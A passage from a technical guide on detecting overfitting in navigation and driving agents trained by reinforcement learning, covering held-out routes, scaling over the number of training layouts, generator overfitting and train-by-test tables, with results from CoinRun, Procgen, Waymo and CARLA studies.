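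At a flipping probability of one half, an object's appearance gives no information about its value. Agents can score well in training only by recognising the level and remembering which of its objects are good, and they can't perform well in testing. They still scored 2.0 out of 2.1 in training on 1,000 such levels. With 10,000 levels, the training score dropped to 1.2, but a larger convolutional network raised it to 1.6, which suggests that network size limited the score.

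This test measures what an agent can memorise, but an agent that can memorise may still learn something general. The same kind of network that memorised 1,000 levels of random rewards scored 2.0 on new levels after training on 1,000 ordinary ones. The test does show that a perfect training score on 1,000 levels is no evidence of general skill, since memorisation alone could produce it.

A navigation team could build its own version, for example by putting two identical doors between the start and the goal in each training building and letting the building's seed decide which one is locked. An agent that does not recognise the building will try the unlocked door first about half the time. An agent that does so 90% of the time in its training buildings has memorised them. This test is worth doing in a separate training run, because the doors would teach the agent a habit that nobody wants in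 the final product.

### Random starts and sticky actions as detectors

Researchers who tested agents on their training levels often relied on added randomness to reveal memorisation. Zhang and colleagues tried two such methods, random starts and sticky actions, in both roles described above.

Random starts and sticky actions helped only a little to prevent overfitting. Training with random starts slightly improved scores on new empty-room levels, but the agents could still fit training levels with random rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions gave much the same result. In the tunnel mazes, test scores improved, but serious overfitting remained.

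Random starts and sticky actions mostly failed to detect overfitting. The researchers took agents that had trained without either method and ran them on their training levels with random starts, sticky actions or both. In the empty room, agents that did badly on new levels kept high scores in all three conditions. Even when the stickiness approached 1, so that the simulator almost always executed the action from one step earlier, scores dropped only slightly. This is probably because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next, so a late action usually still brings the agent closer to its target.

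The team also tried a harsher version in which the simulator repeats the last action it executed, so one old action can persist for many steps. At high stickiness every agent failed, whether it had trained on 10 levels or 10,000, so this version does not measure generalisation either.

The results from the tunnel mazes are less clear-cut. An agent trained on 10 mazes coped with sticky actions, but when it started one of those mazes from an unfamiliar position, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. An agent trained on 10,000 levels had no trouble from the same position. Random starts can therefore catch an agent that has memorised only what to do near its usual path. They did not catch an agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, which had learned to get around a maze from anywhere but had also memorised which objects were good in each level. The researchers picked these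 single episodes as typical, so they illustrate how the methods work but are weak evidence of how often they work.

If an agent's score collapses when it starts from random positions in its training layouts, the agent depended on its usual routes. A stable score is ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to navigate or may have memorized the layouts. Only a test on held-out layouts can distinguish these cases.

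### Later agents with memory

Both experiments used small agents. Researchers have since trained agents with much longer memories on far more varied tasks, and the newer results overturn part of what Dhiman and colleagues found.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, used a small recurrent agent that could perceive only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze. After each success, the simulator returned it to the start with its memory intact. On 10,000 unseen mazes, the agent reached the goal 96% of the time. Its paths grew shorter from one attempt to the next, and by the last attempt its path optimality was 0.92, where 1 is the shortest possible path. So a recurrent agent can learn to explore an unfamiliar maze and then use what it found to take shorter paths.

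Two features of the training probably helped. The researchers replaced all their mazes with 200 new ones after every round, so memorising them would not help in later rounds. They also scored each candidate agent on the length of its last successful path, which rewards learning from earlier attempts. The task was also easier than Dhiman's stage 5 because the start and goal stayed the same within each maze, so the agent only had to remember one good route.

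*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) removed that shortcut. Its agent used a camera to search for small objects in unseen simulated houses, with a new random start and target each episode. Its network was a transformer, which can look back over thousands of earlier observations. Over 15 episodes in the same house, its success rate rose from 23% to 43%, and its SPL (success weighted by path length) rose from 0.07 to 0.188. An agent with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent memory, started at about 10% and did not improve. The type of memory may therefore partly explain the 2018 result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Jin and Jia succeeded with a simple recurrent network.

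The same experiment also shows how the choice of measure matters. Between 262 million and 367 million training steps, the agent's success rate rose by 2% in its first episode in a house and by 10% after 15 episodes. A standard evaluation, which wipes the memory and tests one episode at a time, would have missed most of the improvement.

Elawady and colleagues also found that an agent that can overfit its training houses has no incentive to use what it has just explored, because it already knows where everything is. They therefore created many different arrangements of objects in each house. Random goals in training prevented one kind of overfitting and also gave the agent a reason to learn to explore and remember.

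*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same task, includes a more direct check than the latency ratio. It compares a transformer with an otherwise identical version trained without the ability to look back at earlier episodes. In 12 unseen houses, the restricted version did significantly worse than the full version, whose success rate kept rising for about 10,000 steps. Both versions faced the same houses and targets, so the difference comes from using information gathered during exploration, not from an easy first search. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports a similar gap between agents with and without recurrent memory in a foraging task, where the agents with memory explored at first and then returned to food patches by direct routes.

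Gupta and colleagues trained on 11,100 arrangements of objects, but in only 37 houses, so the relevant sample size for a claim about new houses is 37.

### New starts and new goals are different tests

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent learning* that agents often don't know the way to everything in a building they have crossed thousands of times. They trained agents in a fixed set of mazes, each containing 20 objects. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training, while the other five never did, though the agents passed them many times.

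The researchers then tested the agents in the same mazes, once with familiar goals and new starting points, and once with the five objects that had never been goals. The agents did far worse with the new goals, and part of their score there came from exploring until they came across the object. Training had taught them how to reach their 15 goals but very little about the rest of the maze.

Adding records of relevant past episodes to the agents' memory improved their scores, but they still scored much lower on the new goals than on the familiar ones. The records were preselected and contained the information the agents needed, but this did not make up for never having practised the trip.

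This qualifies the earlier point that an agent trained on random routes can still memorise a whole map. An agent memorises what its training rewards, which may be only a set of routes to familiar goals. Such an agent would score well on a test that changed only the starts. If the claim is that a robot can go anywhere in a building it knows, the test needs goals the robot has never had to reach.

Lampinen and colleagues held out different objects in different mazes, which is worth copying. Every object was a goal in at least one maze, so the agents knew what each one looked like and had practised looking for it. If the same five objects had been held out everywhere, a low score could have meant either that the agents didn't know the way or that they didn't recognise the target.

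### Setting up a route test

Many current studies generate new layouts as well as new routes. Jestel and colleagues, for example, replaced their training maps with newly generated ones every million steps. This makes memorising any one layout much less useful. Testing new routes in familiar layouts is still necessary when few layouts are available, as with scanned buildings, or when the robot will always work in one place. This intermediate test also separates the effect of new routes from that of new layouts.

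The tester should set aside some starts and goals in each training layout before training begins. This gives four groups of test routes: familiar starts to familiar goals, new starts to familiar goals, familiar starts to new goals, and new starts to new goals. If the success rates are 95%, 93%, 61% and 58% respectively, the agent has learned to reach the familiar goals but hasn't learned the layout of the building. Reporting only the 77% average would hide the gap between familiar and new goals.

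All agents in a comparison, including the reference agent, should run the same list of routes. Machado and colleagues point out that scores from different starting states may not be comparable, since starting late in a game can make the full score impossible to reach. In navigation, starting one room from the goal creates the same problem. The list should also vary the direction the agent faces at the start. Dhiman and colleagues' agent tended to set off the way it was facing, so it would have appeared expert at choosing the shorter route if every start had faced that route.

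Finally, the tester has to decide whether to wipe the agent's memory between episodes, and report the choice. Wiping it tests what the agent learned in training, while keeping it tests what the agent can learn during the test. If the agent keeps its memory, its score depends on how many episodes it has already had in that layout, so the results should give the first episode and the later ones separately. An agent with a long memory should take both tests, because with its memory kept it can score well by learning quickly after a weak first search, and a visitor's first delivery would still be late.

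## How many training layouts an agent needs

New routes test an agent only in layouts it was trained on. An agent trained on only a few layouts usually does badly on new ones. In published experiments, the number of training layouts that was enough has ranged from hundreds to about 100,000, so a team has to measure the number for its own task.

### Training on growing sets of layouts

The tester trains separate agents on increasingly large sets of layouts, runs them all on the same held-out layouts, and plots each agent's training and held-out scores against the number of layouts it trained on.

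Each training set should be several times larger than the last, for example 10, 30, 100 and 300 layouts. Adding 20 layouts can make a big difference to an agent trained on 10, but hardly any to one trained on 300.

All the agents should train for the same number of steps, or those with more layouts may do better just because they trained longer. When Cobbe and colleagues ran this procedure on a video game in 2018, every agent got 256 million steps. An agent with 100 levels would have played each one roughly 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels roughly 125 times.

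Luck in the choice of layouts can distort the curve. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained sidewalk robots to imitate human operators, using recordings from different numbers of places. Robots trained on one set of eight places got stuck spinning in circles on a test route in Kenya, which put a dip in the curve. Robots trained on larger sets that included those eight places did not. Cobbe and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their experiment five times with newly generated training levels.

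A team that uses the curve to decide how many layouts to build or buy should measure held-out performance on validation layouts and save the test set for the final agent.

The two scores can move in several ways as the number of layouts grows:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out score rises towards a steady training score | The agent relies less on memory | Whether the next increase still helps |
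| The held-out score levels off well below the training score | More layouts of this kind no longer help, or the held-out layouts are harder | The reference agent's score on both sets |
| Both scores level off together at a low value | The agent can't do the task well even in familiar layouts | The reward, the network and the length of training |
| The training score falls | The network or the training time is too small for so much variety | A larger network or longer training |
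| The training score rises | Skills learned in some layouts help in others | Whether the held-out score rises too |

### A robot on 250 obstacle courses

Xu and colleagues applied this procedure to their simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot. They built 300 static obstacle courses, held out 50 at random, and trained agents on 5, 10, 50, 100 or all 250 of the rest. The agents used a plain network with no memory of earlier laser scans. Each result is an average over three training runs.

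Success on the unseen courses rose from 43% with 5 training courses to 65% with 50 and 74% with 250. Agents trained on 50, 100 and 250 courses all succeeded about 80% of the time on the same 50 courses, which all of them had practised. The gap between practised and unseen courses therefore narrowed from about 15 points with 50 training courses to about 5 with 250 because the agents improved on unseen courses, not because they got worse on practised ones.

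Xu and colleagues think adding more variety would not close the last 5 points of the gap. This is uncertain because they tested no training set larger than 250 courses, and scores varied by several points between runs. The held-out courses may also be slightly harder. DWA, a conventional planner that needs no training, succeeded on 82% of them, but the researchers don't report its score on the training courses, so it can't be used to compare the difficulty of the two sets.

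Overfitting does not explain most of the remaining failures. Every course was solvable, yet the agents trained on 250 courses failed on about 20% of familiar courses, compared with 26% of unseen ones. DWA scored higher, but its successful trips took 35.6 seconds on average, against 7.5 for the plain agent trained on 50 courses.

The extra courses appeared to matter more on a physical robot than in simulation, where the plain policies trained on 50 and 250 courses differed by only 9 points. The team tried each policy three times in each of three places: a course like the simulated ones, a cramped indoor space and a 30-metre route. The plain policy succeeded in 2 of 9 trials when trained on 50 courses and in all 9 when trained on 250. Chance variation between trials would rarely produce so large a difference, but the team tested only one trained network of each kind. Three successes in three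 trials is also weak evidence that a policy is reliable in any one place.

A safety constraint narrowed the simulated gap without any extra courses. In this method, training maximises

reward − λ × (collisions − allowed collisions)

where λ is a penalty that grows while the robot collides more often than the limit allows, and shrinks otherwise. With 50 training courses, the constrained agent succeeded on 74% of unseen courses, against 65% for the plain agent, while both scored about 80% on the training courses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as regularisation, meaning a restriction on learning that discourages an agent from fitting the details of its training data.

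In simulation, the constraint helped as much as 200 extra training courses. It helped less on the physical robot, where the constrained policy succeeded in 6 of 9 trials.

### Thousands of levels in CoinRun and RandomMazes

Games with generated levels allow much longer curves because a program can create as many levels as the experiment needs. In CoinRun, the main game Cobbe and colleagues used in 2018, a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. In RandomMazes, the agent searches for a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, seeing only the 9 × 9 block of cells around it.

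The table gives the percentage of levels solved, first for training levels and then for held-out levels. Each agent in the last row got a new level in almost every episode.

| Training levels | CoinRun, small network | CoinRun, larger network | RandomMazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
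| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 / 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

Cobbe and colleagues concluded that overfitting was still noticeable with 16,000 levels in CoinRun and strong even with 20,000 in RandomMazes. The CoinRun conclusion applies to the small network, which had a gap of 1.7 points, while the larger network's gap was only 0.3 points. In RandomMazes, the gap was about 12 points at 16,000 levels and did not disappear until 128,000.

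The gap can shrink partly because the training score falls, as it did for the small network. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, that network's gap fell from 33 points to 2, because its held-out score rose by 21 points and its training score fell by 10. The larger network's training score fell by little more than 1 point over the same range, so the small one probably lacked the capacity to learn so many different levels.

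In other cases the training score rose. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game where the agent has to explore and collect several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600. The held-out score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. The researchers attribute the later rise in training score to the many easy levels in a large set, where agents learn skills that help them with the hard ones. With 100 levels, agents could do fairly well by memorising, but 1,600 were too many to memorise and perhaps too few to learn from.

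### Why Procgen uses 500 levels

Measuring a complete curve takes a lot of computing. Procgen is a set of 16 generated games, including CoinRun, that Cobbe and colleagues built to measure generalisation. Each training run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so a curve with eight training-set sizes and four runs at each would take about 770 hours per game.

The team produced curves for all 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, and found that closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. For routine comparisons between methods, they recommend measuring only one point on the curve, by training on 500 levels (200 for the easy version of the games) and testing on new ones.

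They chose 500 levels because that is close to where agents begin to generalise. Most agents still overfit heavily at that point, so a method that reduces overfitting can show a clear improvement. This makes 500 levels useful for comparing methods but a poor target for a team that wants a reliable agent. Comparisons still need care, because in some of the games the gap between training and test performance was small only because the agents also did badly in training.

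Results from a single training-set size also can't show how the methods would compare with more data. The two CoinRun networks had almost identical held-out scores when trained on 100 levels, but the larger one was 17 points ahead when trained on 4,000.

### From generated roads to recorded streets

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to driving in *MetaDrive*. Their simulator builds a map by joining road blocks, such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, and rejects any block that would cross the existing road. They trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, five times each. Agents trained on a single map did far worse on new maps than on that one. As the number of training maps grew, success on new maps rose, crashes and driving off the road became rarer, and the gap between performance on training maps and new maps closed.

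The team then imported 1,000 training cases and 100 test cases from streets and traffic recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. More training cases again improved results on unseen ones. But with more than 100 training cases, the agents scored slightly higher on the test cases than in training. Li and colleagues think this is because people had selected the test cases carefully, while the training cases included noisy and invalid ones. Running a reference agent on both sets would have shown whether the test cases were easier.

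Extra layouts helped only if they resembled the test. Agents trained on more generated maps did no better on the Waymo test than agents trained on fewer. When the researchers kept the training set at 100 cases but replaced generated maps with recorded streets, agents succeeded more often on it.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used far more recorded streets. They trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 Waymo scenes and tested on 10,000 held-out scenes, each nine seconds long. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene. Each vehicle had to get within 2 metres of where the recorded driver ended up.

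Agents trained on 10,000 or more scenes showed no significant gap in performance between training and held-out scenes. On average, 99.84% of vehicles reached their goals in a training scene and 99.81% in a held-out scene. Collision rates were 0.38% and 0.44%, respectively.

These averages make the task look easier than it was because they include many vehicles that started right beside their goals and only had to stay put. Without those vehicles, the success rate was 99.40%. In 896 of the 10,000 held-out scenes (about 9%), at least one vehicle crashed, left the road or failed to arrive. This per-scene failure rate is the relevant figure for a claim that a whole junction will run smoothly.

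Agents still failed in rare situations after the average gap had closed. Roundabouts, which were uncommon in the data, made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. When the researchers altered 13 test scenes to place the goals behind the vehicles, so that most would have to turn round, success fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data had made a U-turn or reversed, and most of those that reversed were pulling out of a parking space. After 15 minutes of further training on the 13 altered scenes, the agents succeeded in all of them, but this doesn't show that they could turn round in scenes they hadn't trained on.

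The number of scenes an agent needs also depends on how the other vehicles drive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports on self-play agents trained on 10 to 50,000 scenes. When they drove among copies of themselves, their rate of at-fault collisions fell from 14% with 10 scenes to between 0.5% and 1% with 50,000. When they drove among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving, their collision rate fell from 25.2% to 2% over the same range.

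### Why the number differs so much

Some tasks require the agent to work out more for itself. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, vehicles received the direction and distance of their goals and the positions of road edges up to 50 metres away. An agent in RandomMazes has to search for a goal it can't see and remember which passages it has tried. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this need for memory makes generalisation harder, and they question whether the type of memory they used was suited to it. The number of layouts that seems sufficient also depends on how performance is measured. In the 2018 maze study by Dhiman and colleagues, average reward stopped improving at about 100 training mazes, though the agents had not learned to use what they found while exploring.

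A "layout" can also be anything from one junction to a whole city. The self-play agents in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained on a single map of the Estonian city of Tartu, with 436 km of lanes, plus roundabouts and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. The researchers plan to drive a real car in Tartu, so training on that map suits their purpose, but any claim about other cities would be based on only one city.

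*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) compared five driving policies trained on very different numbers of maps. One trained on only five synthetic towns, and another on about 487,000 Waymo scenes. The simulator varied the traffic, starts, goals, vehicle dynamics and reward weights between episodes. On Waymo scenes and in four cities, the policy trained on five towns averaged 0.722 on a safety score from 0 to 1, and the best policy averaged 0.740. Policies trained only on right-hand traffic also drove well in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

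Wu and colleagues conclude that the randomisation matters more than the number of maps. Their result shows that training on few maps need not lead to poor generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that randomisation is the reason. The comparison includes no policy trained without randomisation, and a town contains many more roads than one recorded scene. Each policy's score in each city also comes from only about 100 scenes, too few to detect small differences.

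The useful number is how many variations the agent saw in training of whatever feature the test changes. An agent trained on a hundred floor plans with the same wallpaper has seen a hundred layouts but only one appearance. In *Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization*, Aractingi, Dance and colleagues (2019) found that agents could overfit even when they trained in several environments at once. The experiments used VizDoom, a simulator made from the video game Doom that has hundreds of surface textures. Aractingi and colleagues proposed combining reinforcement learning with supervised learning, rather than just adding environments, to help agents cope with changes in what they see. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers.

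Training in more places helps more than training longer in the same places. Suomela and colleagues trained 21 policies with different combinations of places and hours of driving, then ran them on real sidewalk robots in four countries. With the total held at 128 hours, each doubling of the number of places cut failures by about 15%. Extra hours from the same places made almost no difference, and about two hours per place seemed to be enough. These robots learned by imitation and were tested in only four places, so the exact figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

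The number of layouts an agent needs may depend on how it learns. Lampinen and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning agents on 3,072 maps, but used only 100 for agents that imitated an expert in a similar task. When they trained the reinforcement-learning agents on 100 maps too, test scores fell sharply. They don't know whether these agents needed more maps because of the learning method or because of the form in which they received information.

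Regularisation can reduce the number of layouts an agent needs. With a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved scores on unseen levels in several ways, including penalising large network weights and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles. The biggest gains came from making actions more random during training, for example by sometimes replacing the agent's choice with a random one. In Zhang and colleagues' grid mazes, however, sticky actions did little to prevent overfitting, so a team should test such remedies on its own task. The 2026 self-play driving study also trained agents to stay close to a model of human driving built from 30 minutes of data. This cut their rate of at-fault collisions among replayed human drivers to 14% with 10 training scenes and to 0.7% with 50,000.

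Such remedies are worth trying before a team pays for more layouts, because each added layout helps less than the last. The scores reported by Xu and colleagues work out to about 13% fewer failures each time the number of courses doubles. That is close to the 15% for sidewalk robots, though the experiments are so different that they may agree by chance. At those rates, halving the failures takes 20 to 30 times as many layouts, so a team with 50 scanned buildings would need at least 1,000.

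## Which layouts to hold out

The content of the layouts matters as well as their number, in both the training set and the held-out set. Two training sets of equal size can prepare an agent very differently for the same test. For example, a robot trained in a thousand corridors may never have had to go through a door.

### Three kinds of new layout

A held-out layout can come from the same generator as the training layouts, combine familiar parts in a new way, or contain a part the agent has never encountered.

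| Held-out layout | Example, for a robot trained in simple generated offices | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator | An office from a new random seed | The robot can drive in other offices of this kind |
| Familiar parts, new combination | A door that opens onto a crossing, after training with doors and crossings in separate layouts | The robot can use what it learned about each part when they occur together |
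| New part | A revolving door | The robot can cope with this part, though perhaps not with other new ones |

The tester has to decide what counts as a part, which depends on what the agent can sense. A laser scanner can't distinguish a red door from a grey one, but a camera may. It helps to list the parts before training and count how many training layouts contain each one. A rare part falls between familiar and new, as roundabouts did in the recorded streets that Cornelisse and colleagues used.

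### Overfitting to the generator

An unlimited supply of training layouts does not prevent overfitting if one program generates them all. For *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote level generators for four simple video games and gave their agents a new level in every episode. At the highest difficulty, each game had about 10²⁴ possible levels, so memorising individual levels would not have helped. The team then tested the agents on new generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game.

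In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. Agents whose training levels got harder as they improved won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty, but none of the human-designed ones. Justesen and colleagues describe this kind of failure as overfitting to the generator's whole distribution of levels. A tester who held out only random seeds would have reported 57% and missed this failure. The researchers considered the hardest generated levels about as difficult as the human-designed ones, but they did not check this more firmly by training agents on the human-designed Frogs levels.

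To find out what the generators lacked, the team generated 1,000 levels for each game and plotted them alongside the human-designed levels on a two-dimensional map that places similar levels close together. One human-designed Frogs level was a distant outlier because it has a river on the starting row, where the generator never puts one. The other four were near a small cluster of generated levels, but the agents lost those too. In Boulderdash, a game about collecting gems, all five human-designed levels were distant outliers, but agents still averaged 5 to 10 points on them, compared with 8 on the hardest generated levels. Such a map can reveal a feature that a generator never produces, but in these games it predicted agents' scores poorly.

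Transfer was much better in Solarfox, another collecting game. An agent trained on the hardest generated levels earned 63% of the available points on new levels of that kind and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones. These results come from a single training run.

In the game Zelda, training on an endless supply of generated levels gave agents no advantage over training on four human-designed levels when both groups were tested on a fifth human-designed level. Agents trained on the four levels averaged 1.9 points out of 8 on the fifth, while those trained for equally long on generated levels of increasing difficulty averaged 1.0. The second group did much better on new generated levels, averaging 4.3 points to the first group's 2.4. Both scores on the fifth level are poor, since agents trained on that level reached 5.9, and one level is a small test. Li and colleagues similarly found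 that extra generated maps did not help driving agents on recorded streets.

A test needs an extra set of maps from a different source, such as floor plans of real buildings, to catch failures like the one in Frogs. If the agent does well on new seeds and badly on these maps, more seeds are unlikely to help, so the team should change what the generator produces.

### Training on corridors, doors and crossings

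In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) investigated whether a robot can learn the parts of a building separately and then cope with them together. They trained a simulated wheeled robot in simple walled layouts, such as a corridor, a door exit or a crossing, and tested it in three more complex layouts, G, H and I. Layout H combined the most features, with corridors, doors, obstacles and intersections.

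The policy received 128 laser distances, the goal's position and six waypoints spaced a metre apart along a route that a planner had computed from a map. Because the robot always had a route to follow, the tests measure how well it steers through tight spaces among people, not whether it can find its way. It would also have gained little from memorising the turns in a training layout.

The pedestrians followed ORCA, a model in which each walker shares responsibility for avoiding collisions. An episode was a success if the robot came within half a metre of the goal in 125 seconds without hitting anything. The table gives success rates, with the number of pedestrians in brackets.

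| Training layouts | G (3) | H (6) | I (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door exit only | 68% | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| Crossing only | 92% | 70% | 96% | 86% |
| Corridor, door exit, crossing | 96% | 96% | 93.5% | 95% |
| Corridor, door exit, one other | 92% | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Corridor, crossing, one other | 96% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Corridor, two others | 96% | 78% | 74% | 83% |
| None (conventional planner) | 92% | 89% | 91% | 91% |

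The two policies trained on a single layout scored above 90% in their training layout but between 68% and 96% in new ones. Training on a corridor, a door exit and a crossing raised the scores in new layouts to between 93.5% and 96%. Training on three layouts was not enough by itself, though. A policy trained on three layouts that included neither a door exit nor a crossing scored 74%, 78% and 96%, slightly lower on average than the policy trained on a crossing alone.

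Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues conclude that a policy generalises better when its training layouts contain the parts of the test layout. The results support this only in part. The policy trained without door exits did as well as the one trained on all three parts, so practice at doors seems to have added nothing once the robot had practised at crossings. Perhaps the robot learns most of what it needs at a door there. Performance fell by a few points when only the crossing was left out, and by about 20 points in layouts H and I when both were left out.

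Small differences in the table mean little. The policy trained on a corridor, door exit and crossing scored 93.5% in layout I with four pedestrians, and 98% when the team repeated the test under the same stated conditions. Each row also comes from a single trained network, so even the 20-point falls could be partly due to an unlucky training run.

The reference agent is the planner in the last row, a standard one from the robotics software ROS. It scored about 90% in all three layouts. The crossing-only policy scored 96% in layout I and 70% in H, while the planner scored 91% and 89%, so a general difference in difficulty does not explain the policy's drop. In layout H, the policy hit fixed obstacles in 28% of episodes and pedestrians in only 2%, which also suggests that the layout's geometry caused the drop. The planner had an advantage because the team had tuned its settings in the test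 layouts.

### More pedestrians in the same layout

The number of pedestrians differed between the three test layouts, so comparing them mixes the effects of geometry and crowding. The researchers also varied the number of pedestrians in layout I alone, using the policy trained on a corridor, a door exit and a crossing.

| Pedestrians | Policy: success | Policy: hit a pedestrian | Planner: success | Planner: timed out |
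|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 90% | 7% |
| 6 | 95.5% | 4% | 77.5% | 19% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 10% | 74% | 23% |
| 12 | 88% | 11.5% | 70% | 26% |
| 16 | 80.5% | 19% | 62% | 35% |

Crowding makes this layout harder for both the policy and the planner. Between 4 and 16 pedestrians, the policy's success rate fell by 17.5 points, while that of the planner, which was not trained, fell by 28. The policy's drop is therefore not evidence that it overfit to quiet corridors.

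In the table, the planner succeeded in 89% of episodes with six pedestrians in layout H, but only 77.5% with the same number in layout I. H was therefore easier for the planner, which strengthens the case that the crossing-only policy failed in H because the layout was unfamiliar.

The policy beat the planner at every crowd size, but the two failed in different ways. With 16 pedestrians, the policy ran into someone in 19% of episodes, while the planner did so in 1% and mostly stood still until time ran out. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues point out that a real robot could have a separate safety stop. Without one, the planner would be the better choice for many buildings.

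### Did the policies overfit to the scanned buildings?

The same team trained two more policies, one in a 3D scan of a real supermarket and the other in a scan of a real apartment. They tested these two policies, along with the one trained on a corridor, door exit and crossing, in both scans and in layout H. Every test had six pedestrians.

| Trained in | Tested in supermarket | Tested in apartment | Tested in layout H |
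|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | 75.3% | 43.3% | 88.0% |
| Apartment | 78.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Corridor, door exit, crossing | 77.0% | 66.0% | 96.0% |

The researchers found that the policies trained on scans did much worse in layouts they had not trained on than the policy trained on simple layouts did. They infer that the scan-trained policies' scores in their training layouts came from overfitting.

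This inference is doubtful for the supermarket policy. Its score fell from 75% in the supermarket to 43% in the apartment, but it scored 88% in layout H, which it had also never seen. Both of the other policies did slightly better than it in the supermarket, so if it had memorised that layout, doing so gave it no visible advantage. Its low score in the apartment does show a failure to generalise, because the apartment policy reached 84% there. The supermarket policy hit fixed obstacles in 39% of its apartment episodes, so a likely explanation is that the supermarket gave it too little practice in tight spaces.

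The evidence is stronger for the apartment policy. It beat the other two in the apartment by 18 and 41 points, but in layout H it scored 32 points less than the policy trained on simple layouts. What it learned was still useful in the supermarket, where it lost only 6 points and had the best score of the three.

A tester can put a number on the advantage of training at home. Let s(A, B) be the success rate of a policy trained in layout A and tested in layout B. Then

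home advantage = ½ × [(s(A, A) − s(B, A)) + (s(B, B) − s(A, B))]

Each inner bracket compares two policies in the same place, so the difficulty of that place cancels out. If one policy is better everywhere by the same amount, that cancels too, because it lowers one bracket and raises the other equally. For the supermarket and the apartment, the result is ½ × [(75.3 − 78.0) + (84.0 − 43.3)] = 19 points. Both brackets belong in the report because the average hides a large difference between them. Training in the test layout changed the result by about −3 points in the supermarket and +41 in the apartment.

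### Why the whole table is needed

A tester who had only the supermarket policy could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the test layout. Its fall from 75% to 43% in the apartment looks like severe overfitting, while its rise from 75% to 88% in layout H looks like excellent generalisation. The table's columns are a better guide to what training in a particular place was worth, because each compares policies with different training in the same place. Along a row, the policy stays the same and the difficulty of the place changes.

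A train-by-test table costs less than it may appear to. Four training sets require four trained policies, not sixteen, and running each policy in every layout is usually cheap beside training it. Several training runs per row would be better still. Two more rows are worth adding:

- a policy trained on all the training sets together, to show whether variety makes up for what each set lacks;
- a reference agent.

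Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues did not include the planner in their table for the scanned buildings. The planner's score in the supermarket would have helped show whether the three policies all scored only about 77% there because the supermarket is hard or because they shared a weakness.

An unfamiliar layout can also be easier than the training layouts. The policy trained on a corridor, door exit and crossing succeeded in every episode of an open-space test, in which pedestrians cross a circle 8 metres wide. SARL, an earlier learned policy that had trained on that task, also succeeded in every episode. A tester who held out only open spaces would conclude that the policy generalises perfectly.

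### CARLA's first split: Town 1 and Town 2

The driving simulator CARLA comes with a small set of ready-made towns, and many researchers train an agent in one and test it in another. The paper that introduced the simulator, *CARLA* (2017), started this practice, using Town 1 for training and Town 2 for testing. It compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning with one that imitated human drivers and with a modular system, in which a perception network feeds a rule-based planner. The table gives their success rates in Town 1 and then in Town 2, in weather used for training.

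| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Modular system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 89% / 74% | 95% / 97% | 98% / 92% |
| One turn | 34% / 12% | 89% / 59% | 82% / 61% |
| Any destination | 14% / 3% | 86% / 40% | 80% / 24% |
| Any destination, with traffic | 7% / 2% | 83% / 38% | 77% / 24% |

The Town 1 scores come from new starts and goals, so the comparison does not mix the effect of a new town with that of a new route. But Town 2 has different textures and 3D models, so it differs from Town 1 in appearance as well as layout. Its routes were also shorter, averaging 360 metres to any destination against 770 in Town 1, which should have made them easier. Collisions did not end an episode, so an agent could hit a car and still succeed.

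The reinforcement-learning agent's 11-point drop in reaching any destination is weak evidence of overfitting, because the agent succeeded only 14% of the time in its training town and had hardly learned the task. The other two systems had learned it, and they lost more than half their success rate in Town 2. The paper concludes that new weather was easier to handle than a new town. That was clearly true of those two systems, but on the tasks with turns the reinforcement-learning agent did about as badly in new weather as in a new town.

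### Recent tests in unseen towns

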